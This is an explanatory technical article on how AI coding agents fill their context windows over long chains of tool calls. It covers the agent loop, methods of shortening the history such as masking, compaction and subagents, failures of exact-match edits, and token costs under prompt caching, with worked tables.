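# Context windows and long chains of tool calls in AI software engineering

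## What does a coding agent's context contain?

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model (a neural network that takes in and produces text) to do software work, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. The model cannot open a file or run a test itself, so an ordinary program around it, called the harness, does these things and passes the output back to the model as text. The model's request for such an action is a tool call, and the text that comes back is a tool result.

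Models process text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. The context is all the text that the model receives for one call. The context window is the maximum number of tokens that the model can take in and produce, combined, in one call, so a model with a 200,000-token window and a 190,000-token context has room for only 10,000 tokens of output. Windows have grown quickly since GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with a window of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. OpenAI lists a window of 128,000 tokens for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and *Context windows*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, lists a million for the company's newest models.

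Coding agents make dozens or hundreds of tool calls on one task, and by default the harness adds every result to the context. Whether this work requires a large context window, as people often claim, depends on what the context holds and how much of it the agent still needs later.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the centre of Codex. Other coding agents work in much the same way.

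1. The harness assembles the first context, which contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model.
2. The model produces either a final message to the user or a tool call, for example a request to run the command that prints a file.
3. The harness runs the command and appends the tool call and its result to the end of the context.
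4. The harness sends the whole context again, now longer, and the model produces its next message or tool call.

The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, which could exhaust the window by themselves, as Bolin points out. If the user then replies, the harness appends the reply to the existing context and continues.

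The harness has to resend everything because the model keeps no memory between calls. OpenAI describes each request as "independent and stateless". If the model reads a file at its third call, it can use the contents at its fiftieth only if the harness includes them again. Otherwise, the model has to reread the file or work without it.

Providers store some data between calls, but this does not shorten the context. OpenAI lets a developer send the identifier of an earlier response instead of the full history, which its servers then fill in. The earlier text still goes into the model, and OpenAI bills all of it as input. (Codex does not use this option, partly because some customers do not allow OpenAI to retain their data.) With prompt caching, the provider keeps its computation for the beginning of a context and reuses it when the next context starts with exactly the same tokens. This makes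 the call cheaper and faster, but Anthropic notes that cached text takes up as much of the window as any other text.

### The parts of a context

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* is a simulation of a short Claude Code session from May 2026. Its token counts are illustrative, but they give a sense of proportion. In roughly the order in which they enter the context, the parts are:

- the system prompt, which holds the harness developer's standing instructions on behaviour and tool use (4,200 tokens)
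- tool definitions, which describe each tool and its parameters. Codex sends definitions for running shell commands, keeping a plan and searching the web, plus those of any tools that the user has connected
- project instructions, which a team keeps in a file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md and which cover build commands, conventions and architecture (1,800 tokens, and another 320 for the user's personal preferences)
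- smaller items such as the working directory and operating system (280), notes from earlier sessions (680) and one-line descriptions of optional instruction files (450)
- the user's task (45)
- the model's own messages, including its explanations, its tool calls and the text of its edits
- tool results, which include file contents, search results, test logs and error messages

Everything before the task comes to 7,850 tokens in the simulation and stays about the same size however long the run lasts. To shrink this part, Claude Code at first lists only the names of tools from outside services, which takes up 120 tokens, and loads a full definition when the model searches for it. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the company also removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models, with no measurable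 loss on its coding evaluations. The figure of 4,200 tokens above is therefore probably too high for those models. During a run, the context grows as the model's messages and the tool results are added.

### One bug fix in six calls

In the simulated session the user asks Claude Code to fix a bug: people get an "unauthorised" error after the application refreshes their login. Anthropic does not divide the session into calls, so the division into six below is just one plausible way for it to run. The token counts are Anthropic's. (The file tokens.ts deals with login tokens, which have nothing to do with the tokens that models read.)

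| Call | New in the context | Tokens sent | What the model produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start-up content and the task | 7,895 | A request to read auth.ts |
| 2 | auth.ts (2,400) | 10,295 | Requests to read tokens.ts and middleware.ts |
| 3 | Both files (2,900) and a project rule that loads automatically (380) | 13,575 | A request to read the test file and a search for "refreshToken" |
| 4 | auth.test.ts (1,600), a rule about tests (290), search results (600) | 16,065 | An explanation of the bug, an edit to auth.ts and a new test |
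| 5 | The explanation and edits (1,800), notes from an automatic formatter (220) | 18,085 | A request to run the tests |
| 6 | Test output (1,200) | 19,285 | A 400-token summary for the user, with no tool call |

The run ends with 19,685 tokens in the context. The four files account for 6,900 of the 11,790 tokens added after the task arrived, or nearly 60%. The user sees little of this because the terminal shows each file read as a single line. The model receives auth.ts five times, once in every call from the second to the sixth, and the six calls together send about 85,000 tokens. After the fourth call, the context contains the old text of auth.ts and, further down, the edit that changed it, but no complete copy of the updated file.

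This is a tidy example. The files are short, the first fix works, and the counts leave out the model's thinking.

### Thinking tokens

Most current models write out reasoning before they answer, and often between tool calls as well. Anthropic calls this text thinking and OpenAI calls it reasoning. Users see only a summary of it or none at all, but its full length takes up space in the window during the call that produces it, and both companies bill it as output. *Reasoning models*, an OpenAI guide from the time of GPT-5.5, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response and recommends that developers new to these models reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output.

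Whether the thinking stays in the context depends on the provider and the model. Anthropic's *Thinking* defines a chain of tool calls of any length as one turn and requires the harness to send the thinking back unchanged with the tool results. The thinking therefore accumulates as long as the agent works without a new message from the user. When the user writes again, older Claude models drop the thinking from earlier turns. Opus models from 4.5 on, Sonnet models from 4.6 on, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models keep it as ordinary history.

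According to OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.5, reasoning drops out of the context between user turns, but OpenAI urges developers to pass it back during a chain of tool calls. Newer OpenAI documentation includes a setting that keeps reasoning from all earlier turns. OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many companies' models, lists this setting only for GPT-5.6 and newer. Because the rules change between model generations, anyone budgeting context should check the current documentation for the exact model.

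### Ways to shorten the history

A harness does not have to send the full history every time. There are three common ways to send less:

- Masking replaces old tool results with a short placeholder.
- Compaction replaces older history with a shorter version, usually a summary that a model writes.
- A subagent is a second model instance with its own context, which does part of the work and returns only a short result.

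The later part of the simulated session includes two of them. The user asks for a subagent to investigate how the application handles session timeouts. The subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files in its own context and returns 420 tokens to the main one. The user then runs compaction, which reduces the main context from about 22,200 tokens to about 9,100, of which 7,400 are start-up content that reloads. The exact code that the model read earlier is no longer in the context. Some harnesses keep part of the history word for word. Pi, the coding agent described in Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026), keeps roughly the last 20,000 tokens and summarises what came before.

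Anthropic now limits this kind of editing. Under the policy in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company's servers return an error if the system prompt, tools or earlier messages sent back with a piece of thinking differ from those that produced it. The check applies to several recent models for accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, and to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. It is meant to stop outsiders from extracting Claude's reasoning to train other models, but it also affects harnesses that rewrite their own history. They must either use Anthropic's compaction service or let the servers discard the affected thinking.

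### Two forms of the claim

The strong form of the claim that coding agents need a large window is that the window must hold the whole run, from the first call to the last. The weak form is that it must hold the agent's instructions and the files the agent needs at one time.

Some notation helps to show how far apart these are. Let S be the size of the start-up content and the task, and let call i add aᵢ tokens to the context, counting both the model's output and any tool result. For a run of n calls, the strong form requires a window of at least

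S + a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

The weak requirement is S + F, plus room for the answer, where F is the most code the agent must have in context at any step. The strong requirement rises with every call, but F depends on the task and on how the relevant code is spread over files, so a run of 300 calls may have the same F as a run of 30.

For the bug fix above, the strong form requires 19,685 tokens. The weak form requires about 14,800, plus a little room for output, assuming the agent needs all four files at once. Either fits in any current model's context window, but over hundreds of calls the difference can determine whether a given window is big enough.

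The strong form is wrong if agents can mask, compact or delegate and still complete as many tasks as agents that keep everything. Anthropic's advice leans that way. *Effective context engineering for AI agents* recommends masking as one of the safest ways to shorten a history, because an agent has little use for the raw result of a much earlier call. The weak form is harder to refute, because that would take an agent that makes correct changes from fragments or summaries of the files involved. Both forms concern only whether the text fits. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the context grows, so a model may overlook something even when the text fits easily.

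Studies of coding agents often use two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real GitHub issues that human reviewers checked. For each issue, the agent has to change the project's code so that a set of tests passes. Terminal-Bench consists of end-to-end command-line tasks, such as building a program or configuring a server, and automatic tests check the final result.

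## Why must source files stay in the context?

A coding agent needs the text of a file in context at least twice, first to understand the problem and again, often much later, to change the code. The amount of code that must be in context at one step (F above) therefore depends on what the model needs from each file when it makes an edit, and how precisely it needs it.

### Edits have to match the file exactly

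Many coding agents edit a file by replacing a string. With the str_replace command in Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, the model writes the old text and the new text, and the harness finds the old text in the file and replaces it. The model has to reproduce the old text exactly, including spaces and quotation marks. If the function's code is no longer in context, the model can only guess at the wording, even if the context still describes what the function does.

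OpenCode, another coding agent, has typical rules for edits. An edit fails unless the old text occurs exactly once in the file, so the model may have to copy several neighbouring lines to make the match unique. *AT-AT* (2026), a method that automatically improves tools using records of earlier runs, rewrote OpenCode's description of the edit tool. The new description includes instructions to reread the file after a failed match and copy the exact bytes, including indentation and line endings.

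Some harnesses accept edits that don't match the file exactly. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an edit tool that tries nine ways of matching in turn. It starts with an exact match, then ignores differences in spacing or indentation, and later accepts a block if its first and last lines match and its middle is roughly similar. This lets an edit with the wrong indentation succeed, but a loose match may also overwrite lines that differ from the ones the model meant to replace.

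Failed edits are common even among capable models. *CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 averaged 0.85 text-editing errors per task on SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5-mini 1.13 and Qwen3-Coder-480B 0.91, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B averaged 13. Kim and colleagues also built an alternative in which the model names a function and supplies its new version, without repeating the old one. Errors fell to 0.10, 0.25 and 0.22 per task for the three stronger models, but only to 10.2 for Qwen3-32B. The cause of the original errors is not entirely clear, because Kim and colleagues attribute them mainly to inexact matching but also report that messages about missing or duplicated text do not appear in the logs.

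*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) covers 4,000 runs of two open-source agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, with four models. Edits that failed because the text to be replaced was not in the file were more common in runs that did not solve the task. The mismatch was typically a difference in formatting or another small detail. In one run, the agent tried to edit the same file 183 times without success and stopped only when it reached its cost limit.

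A harness may also reject edits to files that the agent has not read in the current session, as the one built for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does. That harness also stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, to detect changes made since the read. The read requirement prevents blind edits, but it doesn't ensure that the file's text is still in the context. A file that the agent read at call 5 still counts as read at call 35, even if the harness has since masked the text.

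### Code in other files

An edit can fit the file it changes and still clash with the rest of the project. If the new code calls a function defined elsewhere, it has to use the right name, pass arguments of the right types in the right order, and handle what the function returns. It should also follow the project's conventions, such as how to report errors.

Edit tools do little to enforce this. After each edit to a Python file, Fan and colleagues' harness runs a quick check for syntax errors, undefined names and unused imports. The check catches a misspelt function name but not two arguments in the wrong order. Compilers for strictly typed languages catch more, but they still miss two swapped arguments of the same type.

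Agents also miss code that they could reuse. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) follows agents through several successive tasks in one codebase. On average, they read 83.6% of the relevant existing code in the first turn but only 35.4% in the fifth. An agent that has not seen an existing function may duplicate its logic and still pass the tests. The figures count only code read during the current turn, so an agent may still have had other relevant code in context from earlier turns.

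Test failures also send the agent back to code it read earlier. A failing test usually prints the expected result, the actual result and the place where the program stopped, but the mistake may be in another file that the agent read while exploring and had no reason to suspect at the time. To connect the failure to that file, the model needs either the file's text in its context or a good reason to reopen it.

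An agent with the right code in context can still fail. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) sorts failed runs by where they went wrong. For five variants of GPT-5, Qwen3-Coder and Qwen3-235B, the agent had found and edited the right functions but produced an incorrect patch in 64–69% of failures.

### An edit thirty calls after the reads

This example is invented to illustrate the difference that the context makes. An online shop sends invoices with the wrong total to customers who pay in a foreign currency. Three files matter:

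- rates.py defines `convert(amount, source, target)`, which converts an amount from the source currency to the target currency
- orders.py stores the total and currency of each order
- invoice.py multiplies the total by a fixed rate, which is the bug

The agent reads the files at calls 3, 4 and 5. It spends the next 29 calls setting up a test database, reading logs and following a wrong lead about tax. At call 35 it is ready to replace the faulty line in invoice.py with a call to `convert`.

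Suppose first that the three files are still in context. The model copies the faulty line from invoice.py, the argument order from rates.py and the field names from orders.py. The edit works on the first attempt, and the agent runs the tests.

Now suppose the harness has masked the files. The context still includes the model's tool calls, so it shows which files the model opened but not what they contained. If the model guesses at the faulty line, the edit fails and the agent has to reread invoice.py, which takes another call or two. The edit tool has no such check for rates.py. A careful agent rereads that file too, but if an agent guesses the order of the arguments instead, the tool accepts the edit.

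Finally, suppose the harness has replaced the reads with a summary that misstates the function's signature as `convert(amount, target, source)`. The agent rereads invoice.py to get the exact line but has no apparent reason to reopen rates.py. The edit succeeds. Both swapped arguments are currency codes, so Python raises no error, and the conversion runs in the wrong direction. If a dollar is worth €0.90, an order of $100 now appears as €111 instead of €90. A test of foreign-currency invoices would fail, but the agent would have to doubt its own summary to find the reason. Without such a test, the bug reaches customers. If the summary had left out an argument instead, Python would have named the missing argument in an error, and the agent could have fixed the call immediately.

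### AttnCompress: deciding what to keep

*AttnCompress* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-step method that works on tool results and is meant to shorten the history without losing code that the agent might need again.

1. It splits each tool result into blocks. A small model, Qwen3-4B, processes the text, and the method calculates for each line how poorly the model predicted it. A jump in this value often marks a boundary, such as the end of a function or the start of an error trace.
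2. It scores each block by the attention that the small model pays to it at the point where the agent's next message would begin. (Attention is the weight that a model gives to each earlier token.)
3. It keeps the highest-scoring blocks, up to 20% of the tokens, and drops the rest. The two most recent turns stay complete.
4. It scores recent blocks again at every turn. Every ten turns or so it also rescores the whole history, so that a block it dropped earlier can return.

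The team compared this with other methods on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-Coder-30B in the open-source Trae Agent. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Method | Tasks solved | Input tokens per task | Cost per task | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 55.2% | 1,118,000 | $0.119 | 45.9 |
| AttnCompress | 53.2% | 645,000 | $0.095 | 52.4 |
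| AgentDiet (a model rewrites each older step) | 51.2% | 822,000 | $0.143 | 48.1 |
| Summary of older turns | 50.8% | 811,000 | $0.113 | 52.5 |
| Most recent 8,000 tokens only | 49.8% | 588,000 | $0.097 | 51.2 |
| Lingua (a small model deletes single tokens) | 48.7% | 817,000 | $0.091 | 58.3 |
| Random deletion of 75% of older tokens | 48.2% | 904,000 | $0.106 | 61.4 |
| Masking | 47.2% | 629,000 | $0.044 | 63.5 |

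Agents solved the most tasks with the full history. AttnCompress came closest, solving 12 fewer out of 600 attempts while using 42% fewer input tokens and costing 20% less. (The paper's headline savings of 21.6% of tokens and 33.6% of cost are relative to AgentDiet.) Masking was by far the cheapest but did slightly worse than random deletion. This severe form of masking kept only the two latest results, and agents took 38% more steps than with the full history. Zeng and colleagues interpret extra steps as a sign that an agent had to recover lost information.

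The differences between neighbouring methods are small. Over five runs with Qwen3-Coder-30B, full history averaged 44.1% and AttnCompress 43.7%, each with a standard deviation of over two points. AttnCompress saved no money on that model. The order was similar on Multi-SWE-bench-Flash, a set of 300 tasks in seven programming languages, where full history scored 20.3%, AttnCompress 19.7%, AgentDiet 18.3% and masking 15.7%.

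The team also removed parts of the method one at a time, on 100 tasks with Qwen3-Coder-30B. The complete version solved 42 tasks. A version that compressed each result once and never revised that choice solved 37, and one that chose blocks at random solved 35. The five-task difference between the complete version and one-time compression is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that code can become relevant again after the agent has moved on.

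Zeng and colleagues illustrate that idea with a debugging session. In turns 1 to 10, the agent looks through the repository, including a file called utils.py. In turns 11 to 20, it concentrates on auth_service.py, which it believes is causing an error, and the harness discards the contents of utils.py because they are old. At turn 21, a test run shows that the cause is actually a faulty search pattern in utils.py, and at turn 22 the agent has to open the file again. The paper does not link this session to a particular benchmark task.

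The researchers randomly sampled 100 runs in which a model had summarised the history. A language model reviewed the runs and people verified its findings. The agent's focus had shifted in this way in 40 of the runs. The sample contained no runs with full history, so we can't tell how much of the rereading would have happened anyway. Reopening one file may also take only a single call. The researchers warn that summaries can drop or invent details such as variable names and line numbers, as in the currency example, but they did not measure how often this happens.

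### Irrelevant lines and stale copies

Keeping every file also keeps code in the context that the agent doesn't need. In django-11133, a SWE-bench task that Zeng and colleagues examined, the agent needed one method of about 15 lines, make_bytes. It opened response.py, a file in the web framework Django, and received more than 700 other lines with the method. According to *SWE-Pruner* (2026), reading files and directories accounted for 76.1% of the tokens that a simple agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on SWE-bench Verified.

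The first experiments on how much of a file to show were in *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), which tested GPT-4 Turbo, a model with a 128,000-token window, on 300 SWE-bench tasks. The agent viewed files through a scrolling tool that displayed a limited number of lines. It solved 18.0% of the tasks when it saw 100 lines at a time. Showing only 30 lines lowered this to 14.3%, and showing the entire file lowered it further, to 12.7%.

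In the same study, the standard version of the agent kept the last five tool results, collapsed each older one to a single line, and solved 18.0% of tasks. With the full history it solved 15.0%, or nine fewer tasks. The ranking was reversed in the *AttnCompress* experiments, where full history beat masking by eight points. The two studies used different models and agents and kept different numbers of results, so the 2024 figures are better read as a record of one early model's behavior than as a guide to current models.

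Another reason Yang and colleagues gave for collapsing old results is that it avoids showing outdated file contents. When the agent edits a file, as it did auth.ts in the simulated session, the copy in the history keeps the old text. After three edits, the model has to combine the original text with all three changes to work out the file's current contents, and line numbers below the edits may be wrong. If it copies the old version of a line it has since changed into its next edit, that edit fails. The file can also change without the agent, for example when a formatter runs or the user edits it by hand.

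An agent that keeps files in its context has to refresh them, because the copies go out of date when the files change. SWE-agent did this by displaying the updated part of the file after every edit. Summaries also go out of date, because a sentence about a function remains in the summary after the function has changed. *Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026) describes a note-keeping system that checks whether a file has changed since the agent wrote a note about it and, if so, adds a warning to the note.

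### Rereading from disk

A source file does not need to stay in the context just so the agent can see its exact text. If the agent knows which file it needs, it can read it again from disk, and a new read is better than an old copy because it includes every edit so far. Rereading takes an extra call, which is one reason why *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) warns against judging a method only by the tokens it removes. Some products avoid this call by reloading recently used files after compaction.

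Rereading a file works only if something prompts the agent to do it and the agent can tell where to look. A failed edit prompts rereading and its error message identifies the file, but a wrong signature in a summary provides neither the prompt nor the location. Masking is safer because the placeholder and the original tool call show which file is missing. Even so, models often do not retrieve what they have lost. When Fan and colleagues provided a tool for recalling masked results, models rarely used it. In one of Saha's runs, Claude Code had access to a store with four notes relevant to its task and instructions to use it, but never consulted it in 114 turns.

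An agent also cannot reread what is no longer on disk, such as the output of a test run before an edit or the reason for rejecting an approach. Saha tested an extreme case with Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent saw ten facts in a file, the experimenter deleted the file, and the harness then compacted the history 108 times. The facts disappeared at the first compaction and were absent from 106 of the 108 summaries. Late in the run, the agent searched the harness's log files to reconstruct them.

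Agents reread files even when nothing is missing from their context, so the frequency of rereading does not directly measure how much they have lost. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, studied eight models on SWE-bench Verified in a harness that sent the full history with every request. On tasks that all eight solved, about half of the file views and edits by Qwen3-Coder-480B, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi-K2 were repeats on the same file. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had a smaller share of repeats. Across four runs of the same model on the same task, repeated views and edits rose sharply in the more expensive runs, without a matching gain in accuracy.

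Some of these repeats are sensible, since an agent may want to see another part of a file or check an edit. Code quality also plays a part. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), agents working in a messy version of a codebase opened about as many different files as those working in a clean one, but returned more often to files they had already touched.

Saha examined rereading in nine Claude Code runs with Claude Sonnet 5, all on the same feature for Apache Camel, a large Java project. The agents reread content 61 times, and in 24 of those cases (39%) a compaction had occurred since the first read. Three runs accounted for 55 of the 61 rereads and four runs had none, although every run went through at least one compaction. In the worst run, the agent loaded about 31,600 tokens a second time, roughly a sixth of its window. All nine runs passed the tests, so on this one task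 rereading used extra tokens but did not prevent the agent from finishing.

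## How fast does a run fill the window, and at what cost?

A rough model of a run uses two numbers. C₀ is the size of the first context (S above), and d is the average number of tokens a call adds (the average of the aᵢ).

### Context and total input

If the harness removes nothing, the context at call t is

C₀ + (t − 1)d

The context grows by the same amount at every call, so its growth is linear. But the harness sends the whole context every time, and the total input over T calls is the sum of all T contexts:

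T·C₀ + d·T(T − 1)/2

The first term is the starting context, which the model receives T times. The second is the sum 0 + d + 2d + … + (T − 1)d, because the model receives the result of the first call again in all T − 1 later calls, the result of the second in T − 2, and so on. In a long run the second term is by far the larger, and it grows with the square of T. Doubling the number of calls therefore about doubles the length of the context but nearly quadruples the total input.

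Suppose that C₀ is 15,000 tokens and d is 2,500. (The simulated bug fix started with 7,895 tokens and added just under 2,000 per call.)

| Calls | Context at the last call | Total input |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75,000 | 1.1 million |
| 50 | 137,500 | 3.8 million |
| 100 | 262,500 | 13.9 million |
| 200 | 512,500 | 52.8 million |

A run fills a window of W tokens after about (W − C₀)/d calls, ignoring the room that the model needs for output. The answer depends heavily on d. With the same starting context, the window is full after this many calls:

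| Tokens added per call | 128,000 window | 200,000 window | 1,000,000 window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 113 | 185 | 985 |
| 2,500 | 45 | 74 | 394 |
| 5,000 | 22 | 37 | 197 |

The part of the window reserved for output can be large. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, has a window of 1,050,000 tokens but accepts at most 922,000 as input, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a directory entry based on OpenAI's documentation. At 2,500 tokens per call, that is enough for 362 calls.

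### Measured growth

Most of d comes from tool results. In *The Complexity Trap* (2025), Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues ran SWE-agent on a 50-task subset of SWE-bench and found that tool results made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn. The model's reasoning and tool calls made up the rest. At 2,500 tokens per call, that is about 2,100 tokens of tool results and 400 from the model. Tool results would make up a smaller share if the model wrote long passages of thinking that stayed in the context.

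On SWE-bench tasks, 2,500 tokens per call is probably too high. Lindenbauer and colleagues report that their agent had accumulated about 30,000 tokens after 21 turns with nothing removed, or at most 1,400 per turn. In the *AttnCompress* experiments, runs that kept the full history averaged 45.9 steps and 1,118,000 input tokens. With these averages, the formula gives a d of about 1,100 if the starting context was empty, and less if it was not.

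The best figures on the length of whole runs come from *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to read the complete record of a run and judge whether the agent had solved the task. The model can only judge runs that fit in its window, so the researchers counted how many fit at each window size. The runs came from OpenHands, which attempted each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified 32 times, with a limit of 100 steps per run.

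| Window | Runs that fit |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% |
| 256,000 | 100% |

Three quarters of the runs came to between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, and only about 80 of the 16,000 exceeded 128,000. So even if the window must hold the whole run, 128,000 tokens is enough for nearly every run on these tasks. The sizes include the agent's final patch and a short question to the judging model, so the agent's own contexts were probably a little smaller. The paper does not name the model that drove the agent in this count, but the success rates reported with it are close to those for Qwen3-Coder-Max.

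These tasks are single bug fixes, and the 100-step limit cut off any run that would have gone longer. In Lindenbauer and colleagues' main experiments, SWE-agent had a limit of 250 turns but averaged only 50 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and full history.

Larger tasks can use many more tokens. All nine of Saha's Apache Camel runs needed compaction in a window of roughly 200,000 tokens. OpenAI's *Better prompt caching for GPT-6* (2026) describes agents that work for hours on jobs such as refactoring a codebase. A run of 400 calls would reach 415,000 tokens if each call added 1,000, and just over a million if each added 2,500. These figures extrapolate from short runs, and the number of tokens added per call, d, may well be different in long ones.

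### The price of a 100-call run

OpenAI's *Flagship models*, part of the company's price list, gives these prices for GPT-6.2 Astra per million tokens:

| Type of token | Price |
|---|---|
| Ordinary input | $8.00 |
| Cached input | $0.40 |
| Writing to the cache for 30 minutes | $10.00 |
| Writing to the cache for 12 hours | $20.00 |
| Output | $40.00 |

Without caching, the 13,875,000 input tokens of the 100-call run cost $111. With caching, each token costs the write price once and the cached price at every later call:

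- The run writes 262,500 tokens to the cache, at $10 per million, for $2.625.
- It reads the other 13,612,500 tokens from the cache, at $0.40 per million, for $5.445.

With caching, the input costs $8.07 in total, about 7% of the price without it. This assumes that the cache-write price replaces the ordinary input price and that the cached text never expires during the run. With or without caching, 400 output tokens per call add $1.60, and another 1,000 thinking tokens per call would add $4.

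Caching makes the quadratic term much cheaper but doesn't remove it. In this example, writing to the cache accounts for most of the input cost until about the 47th call, and reading from the cache does after that. The price of cached input therefore matters more as runs get longer. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, points out in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026) that OpenAI cut this price from $1 to $0.40 with the new model, but cut the price of ordinary input only from $10 to $8. At the prices of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, the same run would cost $16.89.

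OpenAI gives the discount only when a request reuses the same beginning within 30 minutes. If a slow test suite or the user's lunch break takes longer than that near the end of the run, storing some 260,000 tokens again costs about $2.60. Using 12-hour storage for the whole run would cost roughly the same, so it pays off only if long pauses are likely.

The cache also fails when the beginning of the context changes. *OpenAI Rolls Out Better Prompt Caching for GPT-6* (2026), a news report, lists changes to the model, tools, settings or input as possible causes, and cites OpenAI's advice to keep tool definitions and their order stable. How well a harness avoids such changes makes a large difference. In the report, GitHub's chief product officer says that over several months the company more than halved the share of input that OpenAI's models had to process afresh for its Copilot assistant.

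### The step at 272,000 tokens

According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's documentation page for the previous model, a request with more than 272,000 input tokens costs twice the normal rate for input and caching and 1.5 times the normal rate for output. TrustList reports the same rule for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Flagship models*, from before GPT-6.2, also lists doubled long-context input rates for two cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

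The higher rate applies to the whole request, so going one token over the limit doubles the cost of all its input.

The 100-call run ends at 262,500 tokens, just before the input price doubles. If it continued, call 103 would send 270,000 tokens and cost about 13 cents for input with caching, while call 104 would send 272,500 tokens and cost about 27 cents. Every later call would also be charged at the doubled price unless the harness shortened the history.

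With caching, the input for 200 calls would cost $43.58, compared with $26.02 if the normal rates applied throughout. Two separate runs of 100 calls would cost $16.14. A model with a million-token window can hold the longer run, but cost is a strong reason to stay below 272,000 tokens, regardless of how well the model uses such a long history.

### Keeping a file or reading it again

The same prices show when it is cheaper to keep a file in the context than to drop it and read it again later. Carrying a token through one more call costs $0.40 per million. Reading the file afresh means writing it to the cache again, at $10 per million. The two are equal after

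10 / 0.40 = 25 calls

If the agent needs the file again within 25 calls, keeping it is cheaper than rereading it. Without caching, each call would be billed the full input price for the file, so keeping it for a single call would cost as much as rereading it. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, the break-even point was 12.5 calls. The price increase at 272,000 tokens doesn't change the ratio, because both prices double.

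This calculation leaves out the extra call the agent makes to request the file again. Suppose the file is auth.ts from the simulated session, which has 2,400 tokens, and the rest of the context is 100,000 tokens. Keeping the file in context costs about a tenth of a cent per call. Reading it again costs 6.8 cents: 2.4 cents for the file, 4 cents to resend the rest of the context from the cache, and 0.4 cents for a request of 100 output tokens. This moves the break-even point from 25 calls to about 71. If the agent requests the file together with something else it needs anyway, most of the extra cost disappears.

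The calculation also treats dropping the file as free. It is free only if the file is at the very end of the context.

### Why removing old text can cost more

Caching works only for the unchanged beginning of a context because the model's processing of each token depends on all the tokens before it. If the harness removes a test log from the middle of the history, the provider can still use the cache for the text before the log, but it has to process and store all the later text again, even though that text hasn't changed.

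Let R be the number of tokens removed and L the number of older tokens that come after them. The harness pays $10 per million for L once, when it would otherwise have paid $0.40. It then saves $0.40 per million on R at every call, starting with the current one. The removal pays for itself after

(10 − 0.40)L / 0.40R = 24L/R calls

Removing a 10,000-token log that has 100,000 tokens after it takes 240 calls to pay off, so in most runs it would lose money. Removing a lot of text at once, close to the end of the context, pays off much sooner.

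The cost of a run depends on when masking happens. The table below compares four policies for the 100-call run at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices. It assumes that 2,100 of the 2,500 tokens per call are tool results, that the placeholders take up no space and that the agent makes the same number of calls under every policy.

| Policy | Input tokens | Input cost with caching |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 13.9 million | $8.07 |
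| At call 61, mask all but the latest ten results | 9.7 million | $6.79 |
| At every call, mask all but the latest ten results | 5.5 million | $23.93 |
| At every call, mask all but the latest two results | 3.9 million | $6.41 |

The third policy sends 61% fewer tokens than keeping everything but costs three times as much. At each call it masks the result just before the ten latest turns, so the 25,000 tokens in those turns have to be stored again, at a charge. Keeping only two results also changes the history at every call, but it is cheap because only 5,000 tokens have to be stored again each time. The one-off removal at call 61 costs about 40 cents in new storage and saves at least that much within ten calls.

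The third row's result for masking depends on caching and prices. Without caching, the same policy would cut the input cost from $111 to about $44. In most of Lindenbauer and colleagues' experiments, which used other models and prices, keeping only the latest ten results roughly halved the cost. The cheaper cached input becomes, the more a harness loses by changing its history often. Assuming an equal number of calls favours masking, since masking led to longer runs in the *AttnCompress* experiments.

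The request for a summary can also lose the benefit of the cache. In Lindenbauer and colleagues' set-up, this request started with the summarising model's own instructions, followed by history that had never appeared in that position, so only the instructions could come from the cache. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, sending 165,000 tokens of history this way would cost $1.32. If the harness instead appended the request to the agent's unchanged context, the same history would cost about 7 cents.

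## What happens when the window is too small?

A long history makes every call cost more, but the run can continue while the history fits in the window. Once it no longer fits, the harness must shorten it before the agent can make another call.

### What the provider returns

A tool call can fail before the history fills the window, because the model's output has to fit in the window too. If 8,000 tokens are left and the model uses 6,000 on thinking, a 3,000-token edit will reach the limit partway through, and the harness will receive an incomplete tool call that it can't run.

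With Claude 4.5 models and newer, Anthropic accepts a request even if the input and the maximum output together exceed the window. If the model then reaches the limit, it stops, and the response includes the code `model_context_window_exceeded`. With older models, Anthropic returns an error for the same request before the model writes anything.

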